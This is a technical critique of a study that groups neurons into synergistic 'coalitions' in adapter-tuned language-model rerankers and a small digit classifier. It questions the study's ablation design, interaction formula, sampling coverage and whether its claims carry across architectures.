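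The drops in performance also need careful interpretation, because the models start from very different errors. The next table shows the errors on the query-term ratio alongside the drops for PAS coalitions.

| Model | Error before tuning | Error after tuning | Drop from one coalition | Increase over tuned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3.88 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 21% |
| Mistral | 36.92 | 10.94 | 0.13 | 1% |
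| Pythia | 1.84 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 280% |

The target always lies between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. After tuning, LLaMA and Mistral both have larger errors than that, and Mistral is typically off by about 3.3 on a scale of length 1. Restoring one coalition almost quadruples Pythia's error but hardly changes Mistral's, although the two drops look nearly the same. The same problem affects term frequency, where the tuned errors are 4.49 for LLaMA, 22.23 for Mistral and 0.00 for Pythia.

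These errors may not undermine the result, for two reasons. A model whose answers were all too high by the same amount would have a large error but could still order the passages correctly. That would explain how its coalitions can align with retrieval features. The errors may also come from other training runs. Chowdhury and colleagues report three epochs (passes through the data) of training in the main text, but an appendix lists 0.3 epochs for the models with these errors and one epoch for the relevance models.

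The three models are most comparable on the relevance task. Their tuned scores are 0.750 for LLaMA, 0.757 for Mistral and 0.752 for Pythia, and removing one PAS coalition lowers these scores by 19, 21 and 23 per cent respectively. However, Chowdhury and colleagues did not match any coalition in one model with a coalition in another. They report how strongly the coalitions align on average with the list of search-engine features, but not which features are involved, so LLaMA's coalitions might follow word counts while Pythia's follow passage length. Testing the fourth claim, that groups with the same function exist in both networks, would require comparing the coalitions feature by feature.

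## Does the same method find such groups in a small gated network without attention?

LLaMA, Mistral and Pythia are all transformers with adapters, so tests on them cannot show whether the method needs attention or an adapter. In an appendix, Chowdhury and colleagues ran it on a small classifier of handwritten digits, which has neither, and the method again beat every baseline. Their September 2025 preprint covered only language models, and they added the digit classifier before publication in 2026.

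### The network and its players

The classifier learns from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. A linear layer turns each image's 784 pixel values into a residual stream of 256 numbers. Four gated MLP blocks, which use the same formula as LLaMA's, add to the stream in turn, and a last linear layer computes a score for each digit. The network does not need attention, because each image enters as one vector rather than a sequence of tokens, and the first linear layer already mixes all the pixels. After 20 epochs of training from scratch, the network classified 98.8 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly.

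The players in this network, which Chowdhury and colleagues call neurons, are the 256 coordinates of the residual stream after each block, not the hidden channels of an MLP. The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues implies that these coordinates need not mean anything individually, and that rotating the stream would give almost the same classifier with a different set of players. The argument is not conclusive for this network, because the final normalisation step and the AdamW optimiser both treat each coordinate separately, which may give the axes some meaning. Running the method again after a random rotation would show how much the coalitions depend on the axes.

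The change of players also affects both scores. OCA compares the directions in which players write to the residual stream, but here each player is a coordinate, which is itself an axis of the stream. If the axes serve as the directions, every pair is at right angles and OCA reduces to the correlation between the two activations. Chowdhury and colleagues say that OCA uses weight geometry here, but they don't say which weights. None of this settles what PAS measures for these players.

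Their layer numbering is also inconsistent. They analyse five states of the stream, h1 to h5, but the network has four blocks and their formula for the classifier uses h4. All the examples come from h3, which could be the output of the second block or the third.

### Results against the baselines

The procedure resembles the one for language models and uses the same number of preferred partners and the same candidate set sizes. Chowdhury and colleagues removed one coalition at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on the test images. They compared the coalitions with random groups of the same sizes, an equal number of k-means clusters, and hierarchical clusters merged and split until their sizes roughly matched. The groups average about eight members under every method.

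They also measured how closely each group follows a single digit, using purity and selectivity. To compute purity, they averaged the activations of the group's members, took the 128 images with the highest average and recorded the share of the most common digit. Drawing 128 images at random would give a purity of roughly 0.15. Selectivity is the gap between a group's mean activation on its preferred digit and on the runner-up. They averaged the results over layers h2 to h4.

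| Grouping | Accuracy drop (points) | Pairwise synergy | Synergy ratio | Digit purity | Digit selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| K-means | 0.29 | 0.018 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Hierarchical | 0.33 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| OCA | 0.57 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| PAS | 0.91 | 0.052 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

The intact network gets about 120 of 10,000 images wrong. Removing a typical PAS coalition, which is 3 per cent of the coordinates, lowers accuracy by 0.91 points. That adds 91 errors, an increase of about three quarters. Removing a typical hierarchical cluster adds 33.

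This gap must come from which coordinates are grouped together, not from PAS picking out the important coordinates and leaving the unimportant ones to other groups. Every method divides the same 256 coordinates into about the same number of groups, so the individual effects of a group's members add up to the same total on average under every method. Yet with about 31 groups per layer, the drops sum to 28 points for PAS coalitions and fewer than 6 for random groups.

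This does not mean that the members cooperate. Suppose the network recognises a 7 because its score for 7 is 3 points above its score for 9, and four coordinates each contribute 1 point to this lead. Removing all four turns the lead into a deficit of 1, and the network makes an error. If the four are in different groups, removing any one group leaves a lead of 2 and the answer stays correct. Grouping the four produces a larger drop in accuracy even though their contributions simply add up, so coordinates that support the same digit will look important as a group without any synergy. PAS has an advantage in finding them because it uses the network's output scores and the clustering methods do not. A fairer comparison would include a method that groups coordinates by the digit whose score they raise most. Chowdhury and colleagues did not include one, although OCA's result suggests that access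 to the output does not fully explain PAS's advantage.

The paper also does not report how single coordinates perform. If many coordinates already have a purity of 0.8, a coalition with a purity of 0.86 is a group of similar units that is only slightly purer than they are. The appendix defines a measure of each coordinate's own effect on the network's loss but gives no results for it. Without these figures, the experiment cannot show that the groups explain more than their members do individually.

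### Loops, bars and sevens

Chowdhury and colleagues show the top images for four PAS coalitions from layer h3. One coalition responds almost only to the digits 0 and 8, which share a round loop. Another responds to 3 and 7, which the researchers attribute to a horizontal stroke at the top. A third responds to a mix of 3, 5 and 6, which share a curved stroke, and the last responds almost only to 7.

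To test whether coalitions follow shapes, they used an edge detector and six templates: a top bar, a bottom bar, a left stem, a right stem, a central loop and a diagonal. A template's score for an image is the average edge strength in the matching region, such as the top third for a top bar. A coalition's stroke score is its highest template score, averaged over its top images. In h3, this score is 0.42 for PAS coalitions and 0.29 for hierarchical clusters. They report that the coalition for 3, 5 and 6 scores high on a combined diagonal and curve template, which is not one of the six.

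The stroke score measures the images, not what the coalition detects in them. A coalition that recognised sevens by any means would score high for the top bar, because sevens have top bars. Comparing its responses to flat-topped and round-topped 3s would show whether it detects horizontal bars or recognises sevens some other way, since a detector of horizontal bars should respond only to the flat-topped 3s.

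Three of the four examples, the shape detectors, are also unusual. A coalition whose top images are half 0s and half 8s has a purity of 0.5, while the average is 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Unless the three examples lean heavily towards one digit, they are about four standard deviations below the mean. The typical coalition in this network detects a single digit, which is what training on digit labels rewards.

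The reported sparsity values also do not fit the definition given for them. Chowdhury and colleagues define sparsity as the sum of a coalition's absolute activations over the test images, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. A coalition that was equally active on 1,000 images and inactive on the rest would have a sparsity of 32. They report 1.30 for PAS coalitions and 1.90 for random groups, which would require nearly all the activation to fall on two to four images. They may have used the average activation for each of the ten digits instead, which would limit sparsity to between 1 and 3.2. The ranking of the methods could still be right.

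### Controls with nothing to find

The PAC Top-Cover algorithm divides any layer into groups, so its groups should be compared with those it finds in a network that has not learned the task. Chowdhury and colleagues ran PAS on two such networks, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels.

| Network (layer h3) | Grouping | Stroke score | Digit purity | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
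| Trained | PAS | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Trained | Hierarchical | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Random weights | PAS | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled labels | PAS | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Coalitions found in the network with random weights have a purity of 0.20, close to the 0.18 of random groups in the trained network. The algorithm therefore does not produce high purity from the images or the architecture alone. This is the study's best evidence that coalitions reflect something learned, and the language-model experiments include no comparable test.

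"Shuffled labels" could mean that the network was trained on wrong labels or that the labels were wrong only for the purity measurement. The first is more likely, because the synergy ratio and the stroke score both fell, and neither depends on the digit labels of the test images. How well this network fitted its wrong labels is unknown. If it hardly fitted them, it is little more than a second untrained network. Neither control includes hierarchical clustering or coalition sizes, so the controls do not show whether PAS's lead over clustering disappears without training, or how far the algorithm itself determines the size distribution.

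### How far does the comparison reach?

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that their method is not specific to LoRA-tuned transformer MLPs and that it beats random groups and clustering even in a simple network. They have a good case. The digit classifier differs from the language models in data, task, scale and training procedure, and any of these differences could have broken the method. Yet the five ways of grouping rank in the same order as in the language models, from random groups (worst) to PAS (best). The baselines are better matched in size than before, and OCA also beats clustering, with an accuracy drop 1.7 times as large. The result is evidence against the idea that the coalitions are a by-product of low-rank adapters.

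The same differences make it hard to say what has carried over.

| Item | Language models | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Three pretrained transformers with rank-8 adapters | One gated MLP network trained from scratch |
| Output | One number per query and passage | Ten scores, one per digit |
| Players | About 14,000 MLP channels per layer | 256 residual-stream coordinates per layer |
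| Meaning of ablation | Weights return to their values before fine-tuning | Removal of the coordinate's activation; replacement value not stated |
| Candidate sets drawn | 800,000, of which 80,000 per round | 80,000, of which 8,000 per round |
| Average size of groups | About 28 | About 8 |
| Sizes of baseline groups | Matched for random groups only | Matched for random groups, roughly for hierarchical clusters |
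| Data for evaluation | Queries from a separate collection | Apparently the same test images that formed the groups |
| Reported spread | 95 per cent intervals over three seeds | Standard deviation across coalitions |
| Controls without a learned task | None | Random weights and shuffled labels |
| Test of meaning | Correlation with search-engine features | Digit purity and stroke score |
| Tracking between layers | Layers 7 to 14 | None reported |

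The most important of these is ablation. The digit classifier has no pre-tuning weights to restore, so ablation has to replace the activation itself. This also removes everything the first layer and all earlier blocks have written to that coordinate, whereas ablating an MLP channel affects only one block's contribution. If the replacement value is zero, part of the damage may come from false information passed to later blocks, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2. The drop in performance after ablation therefore measures what tuning added in the language models, but how much the network depends on the ablated activation in the classifier.

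The synergy ratios are not comparable either. The best coalitions in the classifier have a ratio of 0.29, lower than the 0.41 to 0.53 of random groups in the language models. Group size could explain much of this difference. The ratio adds up the interactions between all pairs in a group but divides by effects counted once per member, so it tends to grow with the number of members.

The lack of tracking across layers is a missed opportunity, because tracking would be easy here. Coordinate 17 after one block is still coordinate 17 after the next, with something added to it, so one could check whether the coordinates that form a coalition in h2 also do so in h3 and h4, without the interaction mass or the matching procedure. Some overlap is likely anyway because the stream carries its contents forward, so the coalitions from the three layers are not independent observations. The results also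 appear to come from a single trained network.

### How many pairs did the program see?

Chowdhury and colleagues say they used the same settings for the classifier as for the language models, but the classifier has a tenth as many candidate sets. Its coverage is still far better because it has so few players. If sizes from 2 to 10 are equally likely, a candidate set contains 18.3 pairs on average. The table uses this average for the classifier and for a LLaMA layer of 14,336 neurons.

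| | LLaMA layer | Classifier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 102.8 million | 32,640 |
| Times a pair appears in all sets drawn | 0.14 | 45 |
| Times a pair appears in one round | 0.014 | 4.5 |

In the LLaMA layer, the 800,000 sets cover at most 14 per cent of the pairs. A neuron has about a 13 per cent chance of sharing a set with its best partner, whereas in the classifier it is practically certain to do so. The program draws new sets when it runs out, so coverage over a whole run can be higher. In another appendix, Chowdhury and colleagues write that the algorithm usually converges with no more than 120,000 sets, which would cover about 2 per cent of the pairs in a layer of this size.

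Sampling every pair of players does not guarantee sampling each player's best set. A player reaches its highest possible utility only in a set that contains all three of its best partners. With 80,000 random sets over 256 players, only about one player in 43 gets such a set, so most arrows in the classifier go to partners that are good but not the best. In the LLaMA layer, almost no player gets one. The classifier is thus a better test of the method as designed. Yet PAS beats the best baseline there by a factor of 2.8 in accuracy drop, compared with 3.3 to 4.7 in the language models. Either finding the best partners matters less than the theory suggests, or the other differences between the experiments outweigh its effect.

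The theoretical guarantee in the preprint by Chowdhury and colleagues requires 5.1 million sets per round for the classifier and 24 billion for the LLaMA layer, if the unstated constant in its bound is set to 1. Both runs used fewer sets than this, by a factor of about 640 for the classifier and about 300,000 for the LLaMA layer. The constant is the same in both cases, so the classifier is about 470 times closer to the guarantee whatever the constant's value.

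Other work on hedonic games points in both directions. *Noise Robust Core-Stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games* (2021) quotes an explicit number from Sliwinski and Zick's original paper:

m = (2n³ + 2n⁴) · (1/ε) · log(2n³/δ)

For 256 players this is about 1.7 trillion sets. By contrast, *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) proves that the number needed grows only in proportion to n, if the algorithm returns a division that none of the drawn sets would block. The classifier has 31 sets per player in each round and the LLaMA layer has about 6, so under this result both samples might be large enough, though this again depends on an unknown constant.

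All of these numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so the shortfalls do not prove that the coalitions are unstable. It would be more useful to check directly, by drawing 10,000 new sets and seeing whether fewer than 10 per cent of them block the finished division. This would take little computing time for 256 players, but Chowdhury and colleagues do not report such a count for either kind of network.

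### Which of the six claims does the experiment support?

The first claim, that the method runs on the other network, holds with a reservation. The program returned about 31 groups per layer, instead of one giant group, only after the players were changed in a way that left OCA without its usual ingredient. The second claim, that the groups beat baseline groupings, also holds. Its main weakness is that the groups were apparently formed and tested on the same images, as were the clusters.

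There is almost no evidence for the third claim, that the groups have similar statistics. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a heavy-tailed distribution of group sizes in the language models but give only the average for the classifier. That average, 8, is close to the sizes of the candidate sets.

The remaining claims require comparing particular groups across networks, which is impossible here because the networks perform different tasks. The language model scores passages, so it doesn't need a group that detects loops, and the digit classifier has no query terms to count. The experiment therefore does not meet Trott's minimal standard of shared function. A small transformer trained on the same digits would have allowed the comparison, because one could then check whether it also has a group for the loop in 0 and 8.

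## Does the synergy score mean the same thing in both networks?

PAS produced the best groups in the language models and in the digit classifier, and Chowdhury and colleagues call those groups synergistic in both cases. The label rests on one formula. For two units i and j and any quantity f that a network computes, the pairwise interaction is:

I(i, j) = f(both) − f(i) − f(j) + f(neither)

Here f(i) is the value of f with i in place and j removed. PAS averages this quantity over inputs, using the layer-local score as f. The meaning of a positive value depends on f and on how the experimenter removes a unit, and the two experiments may differ in both.

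### An AND pair and an OR pair

Suppose the output is either 0 or 1. In an AND pair, the output is 1 only if both units are present. In an OR pair, one unit is enough.

| | AND pair | OR pair |
|---|---|---|
| f(both) | 1 | 1 |
| f(i) and f(j) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| f(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Gain from adding each unit alone, summed | 0 | 2 |
| Gain from adding both | 1 | 1 |
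| Damage from removing each unit alone, summed | 2 | 0 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 |

The AND pair is synergistic in the ordinary sense because the two units together produce an output that neither produces alone. The OR pair is redundant. The comparison reverses when we count removals instead of additions. Removing either half of the AND pair destroys the output, so the damage from the two separate removals adds up to 2, while removing both at once does a damage of only 1. Removing one half of the OR pair does no damage, and removing both does a damage of 1.

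The same reversal holds for any f, because the formula can be rearranged in two ways:

I = (gain from both) − (sum of separate gains)

I = (sum of separate damages) − (joint damage)

A positive interaction therefore means that removing both units lowers f by less than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Chowdhury and colleagues write the opposite, that a positive PAS value indicates that jointly ablating two neurons "changes the layer-local score more than additively". This describes the OR pair, but a few lines later they explain positive values as neurons cooperating to produce information that neither could produce alone, which describes the AND pair.

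The first description is correct for neurons that lower the score. If removing either of two neurons alone raises the score by 1 and removing both raises it by 3, the interaction is +1 and the joint change exceeds the sum of the separate changes. For neurons that raise the score, the description does not match the formula.

Removing neurons one at a time reveals both members of an AND pair but misses an OR pair completely. Single-neuron tests could therefore have found the coalitions' members if the coalitions consist of AND pairs. Only a group method could have found OR pairs, but "synergy" is the wrong word for them.

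### The sign changed between versions

In their September 2025 preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the PAS formula. With that sign, an AND pair scores −1 and an OR pair +1, so the algorithm would group neurons that can substitute for each other. In an appendix, they score the finished groups using the formula without the minus sign. Groups chosen for the most negative interactions should then score low, but the PAS coalitions scored highest.

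The published version has no minus sign in either place, but its results for the language models are the same as before, so at most one of the two selection formulas can describe the program that produced them. The simplest explanation is that the minus sign was a mistake in the preprint and the program never used it. But the minus sign makes the formula agree with the description of joint ablation as doing more than additive damage, so the mistake could be elsewhere. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, their code repository includes the scripts that generate the coalitions, which would show whether the program used the minus sign.

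The ablation results fit OR pairs better than AND pairs. In the digit classifier, removing a PAS coalition lowers accuracy five times as much as removing a random group, although the coalitions and the random groups divide up the same coordinates. If the coalitions had grouped AND pairs together, removing them should have done less damage than removing random groups, because removing one member of a pair would already have done most of the harm.

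However, accuracy is a different quantity from the layer-local score, and it can fall more than additively even when the contributions to the score simply add up, as with the four coordinates that support a 7. The same is true of squared error, which two of the language-model tasks use. Suppose a model scores a passage perfectly, removing either of two neurons shifts the score by 0.1 in the same direction, and removing both shifts it by 0.2. The squared error is 0.01 after one removal and 0.04 after both, which is twice the sum of the separate errors. Large drops on those two tasks could therefore come from groups of neurons that merely push the score in the same direction.

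### As written, every interaction is zero

A more basic problem concerns the layer-local score. Chowdhury and colleagues define it as w · h′ + b, where h′ is the residual stream just after the layer's MLP has added its output, and w and b are copies of the model's final readout. If h is the stream before that addition, a_i is neuron i's activation and W_i is its column of W_down, then:

ℓ = w · (h + a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + aₙWₙ) + b

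ℓ = (w · h + b) + a₁(w · W₁) + a₂(w · W₂) + … + aₙ(w · Wₙ)

Each neuron contributes one term to this sum. Resetting neuron i to its old weights changes a_i and perhaps W_i, but it leaves h and every other neuron's term alone. If the reset lowers the score by d_i, then:

I(i, j) = ℓ − (ℓ − d_i) − (ℓ − d_j) + (ℓ − d_i − d_j) = 0

The interaction is exactly zero for every pair in the layer on every input, whatever value replaces the neuron. The second-derivative estimate is also zero, because no term of the sum contains both a_i and a_j.

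Gating does not change this, because it multiplies two values of the same neuron, not values of different neurons. The digit classifier has the same problem even though its players are coordinates of the residual stream, because a linear readout of the stream is a weighted sum with one term for each coordinate.

If the program had computed this score, every pair would have scored zero. The algorithm listing breaks ties by neuron number, which is unrelated to function, so the groups should have done about as well as random ones. But they did much better in both kinds of network, and the reported pairwise values for the language models range from −0.23 to 0.16. The program must have included a non-linear step that the definition leaves out.

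### Where the missing non-linearity could be

Normalisation is the most likely candidate. Transformers normally rescale the residual stream before the final readout, and the digit classifier applies LayerNorm, a standard form of this step, before its last linear layer. Chowdhury and colleagues say they cloned the final head, but not whether the clone includes this step.

A small example shows the effect of normalisation, which divides the stream by its Euclidean length. The stream has two entries, and the readout takes the first. Without neurons i and j, the stream is (0, 15). Neuron i adds (8, 0) and neuron j adds (0, −9).

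| Neurons present | Stream | Score without normalisation | Score with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (8, 6) | 8 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
| Only i | (8, 15) | 8 | 8 / 17 = 0.47 |
| Only j | (0, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 15) | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | | 0 | 0.33 |

Neuron j adds nothing directly to the readout. It has a positive interaction with i only because it shrinks the rest of the stream, which makes i's contribution relatively larger. By contrast, two neurons that each add (8, 0) have an interaction of 0.73 − 0.47 − 0.47 + 0 = −0.21, so neurons that push the score in the same direction look redundant. Both kinds of interaction change the output, but neither requires the two neurons to compute a feature together.

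Another candidate is a function that squeezes the raw score into a fixed range. Chowdhury and colleagues say in an appendix that their reranker outputs a number between 0 and 1, which suggests a logistic function. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the raw score. If the raw score without them is −4, the output is 0.50 with both neurons, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither, so the interaction is +0.28. If the raw score without them is 0, those outputs become 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, and the interaction is −0.28. The same two neurons would be synergistic on irrelevant passages and redundant on relevant ones, and their average interaction would depend on the mix of passages.

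The non-linearity could also come from the rest of the network. The main text refers to "the model's logit output", and only a footnote restricts this output to the layer. If the program ran the ablated stream through the rest of the network, neurons would interact through all the later blocks. In the language models these blocks include attention, which the classifier lacks, so the score would depend on the part of the architecture that the comparison is supposed to vary. This reading is the least likely, because Chowdhury and colleagues say they wanted to measure synergy without including effects from deeper layers.

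Finally, the program may have used the model's error as f instead of its score. For squared error and an additive score, the interaction is 2 · d_i · d_j, which is positive whenever two neurons push the score in the same direction. Since a higher error is worse, a positive value would mean that removing both neurons does more harm than the two separate removals combined. That matches the verbal definition and would explain the large drops under ablation. But the PAS coalitions have reported ratios above 0.8, which is evidence against this explanation. When f is an error, the separate effect f(intact) − f(without i) is negative for a useful neuron, so groups of useful neurons with positive interactions should have negative ratios.

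With each of these candidates, a different kind of pair would score highly. The same wording for both networks does not ensure that the program applied the same non-linear step in both. Normalisation differs even among the language models. LLaMA and Mistral only rescale the stream, while Pythia and the classifier also subtract its mean.

### One score against ten

A reranker outputs one number, but the digit classifier outputs ten, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not say which one PAS uses. For example, two coordinates could raise the score for 7 by 1 and lower the score for 1 by 1, but only when both are present.

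| Quantity scored | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 7 | +1 | Synergy |
| Score for 1 | −1 | Redundancy |
| Average of all ten scores | 0 | None |
| Score for 7 minus score for 1 | +2 | Synergy |

The network's prediction depends only on the differences between the ten scores, so a pair of coordinates that raises all ten equally would have a positive interaction in the first three rows without changing any prediction. The natural score to use is the one for the correct digit. A positive value would then mean that two coordinates jointly support the right answer.

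In the reranker, a positive value means that two neurons cooperate to raise the score, whether or not the passage is relevant. Suppose two neurons together lower an irrelevant passage's score by 1, while either alone has no effect. They form a useful AND pair, but their interaction is −1, so PAS would count them as redundant. If the classifier's version uses the correct digit's score, it does not penalise units that cooperate to rule something out, as long as this raises that score.

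The layer-local score also covers different amounts of the input in the two networks. A reranker such as RankLLaMA computes its score from the last token, and later attention layers bring in information from the other tokens. A score computed directly after layer 7 leaves those layers out. If Chowdhury and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring from the last token, PAS measures only what a layer's neurons do at that token. A neuron that detects a query word in the middle of a passage would not affect that layer's score, even if the model depended on it. The classifier holds the whole image in one vector, so its layer-local score doesn't leave out any part of the image.

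### Do the reported values fit together?

The two synergy measures in the paper are linked by simple arithmetic. In a group of n units:

ratio = (n − 1) × (mean interaction) / (mean separate effect)

The ratio is 1 for a pure AND pair, 0 for an additive pair, and undefined for a pure OR pair, because the OR pair's separate effects are zero. The factor n − 1 also accounts for most of the gap between the two networks. LLaMA's groups average 28 members, so its ratio of 0.86 on the query-term task corresponds to an interaction of about 3 per cent of a separate effect. The classifier's groups have about 8 members, so its ratio of 0.29 corresponds to 4 per cent.

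Solving for the mean separate effect gives a check on the results. Every method divides the same units into groups, so each should give the same mean.

| Grouping | Implied mean effect, classifier | Implied mean effect, LLaMA on query-term ratio |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1.16 | −19.4 |
| Hierarchical | 1.13 | −7.2 |
| OCA | 1.23 | 2.9 |
| PAS | 1.31 | 3.8 |

The classifier's values agree well, and its random groups, at 1.15, fit too, but LLaMA's values differ even in sign. The calculation treats the averages as if they came from one typical group, which is a rough approximation when coalitions vary widely in size. But most of the clusters from k-means and hierarchical clustering have between 20 and 45 members, and their implied means still differ by a factor of nearly three. The scale is also surprising, because the target lies between 0 and 1, yet resetting an average neuron would change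 the score by several points. However, a readout moved to the middle of a model may not keep its original scale.

The language-model values may have been rescaled before averaging, or they may come from different formulas. Either way, the classifier's synergy values are more trustworthy, and comparing the two sets means little until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Selecting and grading with the same score

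Chowdhury and colleagues use the same interaction formula to build the PAS coalitions and to show that they are synergistic. This inflates the result, because a search for high scores also finds pairs whose scores are high by chance. Suppose that no two neurons interact, but estimation error gives every pair a score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 possible partners will appear to have an interaction of about 0.13. Measuring the chosen pairs again on new inputs would bring the average back to zero. The paper doesn't mention using separate inputs to measure synergy.

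Selection and grading overlap only partly, and they overlap more in the classifier. Each neuron points to at most three partners, so in a group of 28 neurons the arrows cover at most 84 of the 378 pairs, while the grade averages over all of them. In a group of 8, the arrows can cover 24 of the 28 pairs. A high pairwise value is thus closer to a restatement of the selection rule in the classifier than in the language models.

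Two results suggest that selection does not explain everything. PAS coalitions in the classifier with random weights had a ratio of only 0.05, although the algorithm had searched for high interactions there too. OCA, which never uses the interaction formula, produced groups with higher ratios than random groups in both kinds of network.

The tests of accuracy, digit purity and prediction are stronger evidence because they do not use the interaction formula. They use the groups the program returned, so their results hold whichever sign or readout it used. However, they are not fully independent of PAS. If PAS scored the correct digit, the labels influenced the groups before the purity test. In the language models, a regression on the groups' activations predicts the target on a separate set of queries, but PAS had selected the groups by their effect on a score trained to match that target.

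These tests show that the groups are useful in both kinds of network, but not that their members cooperate. Testing for cooperation would require comparing the damage from removing a group with the total damage from removing each member separately. In one layer of the classifier, this would take 256 single removals and about 31 group removals.

### Comparison with Shapley interaction indices

PAS measures the interaction of two neurons while all the others are present. The Shapley interaction index, a broader measure from cooperative game theory, averages the same four-term formula over different sets of other players. To calculate it for n players, one picks a number from 0 to n − 2, draws a random set of that many other players to keep, removes the rest and computes I(i, j), then averages the results over all such draws.

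The difference matters when a network has more than one backup. For example, any one of three neurons might be enough to produce an output of 1. With the third neuron present, removing one or both of the others changes nothing, so PAS is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. With the third neuron removed, the other two form an OR pair and the interaction is −1. The Shapley index averages these to −0.5. Judged by PAS alone, the three neurons would look unrelated, although removing all three reduces the output to 0.

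Such cases probably occur in real models, as Yavuz's interchangeable sets of neurons suggest. If two architectures have different numbers of backups, PAS could give different results for the same function. It would detect redundancy with one backup but nothing with two.

For an output that requires all three neurons, PAS gives each pair a value of 1, while the Shapley index gives 0.5 because the pair has no effect when the third neuron is missing. Both measures are zero for the layer-local score as written, because that score is additive for every set of neurons.

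Calculating the Shapley index exactly takes a lot of computation because a layer of 14,000 neurons has an enormous number of possible sets, but random sampling can estimate it. The index also ranks only pairs unless extended to larger sets. Chowdhury and colleagues list the omission of higher-order interactions as a limitation of their method.

### Comparison with information-theoretic synergy

The phrase "information neither could alone" belongs to another tradition, which measures synergy without removing anything. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A simple measure for two units X₁ and X₂ and an output Y is:

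(information that X₁ and X₂ together give about Y) − (information from X₁ alone) − (information from X₂ alone)

A positive value means synergy outweighs redundancy, and a negative value means the reverse. The table compares this value with the ablation interaction for units that are on half the time. The ablation column gives the interaction on inputs where both units are on, and removing a unit means switching it off.

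| Output | Relation between the units | Ablation interaction | Information measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are on (AND) | Independent | +1 | +0.19 |
| 1 if at least one is on (OR) | Independent | −1 | +0.19 |
| Number of units that are on | Independent | 0 | +0.50 |
| 1 if exactly one is on (XOR) | Independent | −2 | +1.00 |
| 1 if both are on (AND) | Always on or off together | +1 | −1.00 |

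The information measure gives AND and OR the same value, because swapping the labels "on" and "off" turns one into the other without changing how much the units reveal about the output. The ablation interaction distinguishes them because "off" means that a unit has been removed. In the last row, each unit alone reveals everything about the output, so the information measure finds only redundancy, but ablation shows that the output still needs both units.

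The third row applies to the layer-local score. An additive output of two units has no ablation interaction, but the pair still carries synergistic information because someone who knows only one unit cannot work out the total. A layer in which PAS is exactly zero for every pair could therefore have a lot of information-theoretic synergy. Findings about this kind of synergy, such as a "synergistic core" in language models, neither confirm nor contradict the coalitions.

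## Does the adapter itself create the groups?

All three language models in the coalition study learned their tasks through rank-8 adapters. An adapter changes every neuron in a layer, but in only a few independent ways, so many neurons change together. If the method detects only this shared change, its coalitions come from the tuning technique, and a model trained another way might not have them.

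### One signal for every neuron

An adapter on W_up adds (α / r) · B · A to the matrix. For an incoming vector h, the product (α / r) · A · h is a list of r numbers, s₁ to s_r, which act as signals. Neuron i's row of B mixes them:

change in neuron i's input = B_i1 · s₁ + B_i2 · s₂ + … + B_ir · s_r

The signals vary from token to token, but every neuron in the layer receives the same ones. Neurons differ only in how they mix these signals, and each neuron's mix stays fixed after training.

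With r = 1 there is only one signal, s, and each neuron's change is a fixed multiple b of it. Take three neurons and three passages:

| Neuron | Passage 1 (s = 2) | Passage 2 (s = −1) | Passage 3 (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (b = 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q (b = 1.5) | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| R (b = −1) | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The changes in P and Q are perfectly correlated, and the changes in R are perfectly anti-correlated with both. The changes in any two neurons that the adapter affects are also perfectly correlated or anti-correlated, even if the neurons were unrelated before tuning.

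The non-linearity that follows weakens the correlation. Suppose the neurons use ReLU, and before tuning, P's input is 4 on all three passages, while Q's is −5 on the first and 3 on the others. Q stays off on passage 1 after tuning, so its activation changes by 0, −1.5 and 1.5 across the three passages, and the correlation with P falls from 1 to 0.65. The neurons receive a shared signal from the adapter, but the original weights still determine which of them can respond to it on a given input. A gated MLP weakens the correlation further, because the gate and up matrices have separate adapters and each neuron multiplies the two results.

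### Eight signals for 14,000 neurons

With r = 8, two neurons' changes no longer have to be perfectly correlated, but 14,000 neurons still share eight signals per matrix. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, the correlation between two neurons' changes equals the cosine between their rows of B. Each row is a direction in eight-dimensional space, and with 14,000 rows in so few dimensions, many must point in similar directions.

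Even if the adapter's rows were random, its low rank alone would make some neurons' changes strongly correlated. Two random directions in eight dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.35, positive or negative. Each neuron in a LLaMA layer would have about 70 others whose changes correlate with its own above 0.8, and about seven above 0.9. A full-rank update could use up to 4,096 signals, one per coordinate of the residual stream. The typical correlation would then be 0.016, and the most correlated of the 103 million pairs would reach only about 0.1.

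Both figures are idealised. Trained rows are not random, and if one or two signals dominate, a rank-8 adapter behaves more like a rank-1 adapter. Full fine-tuning doesn't use 4,096 equally strong signals either. The calculation also compares old and new weights on the same input, but from the second adapted layer onwards the input changes too, so a separate run of the original model would differ in more than eight ways per matrix.

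### Which scores does this affect?

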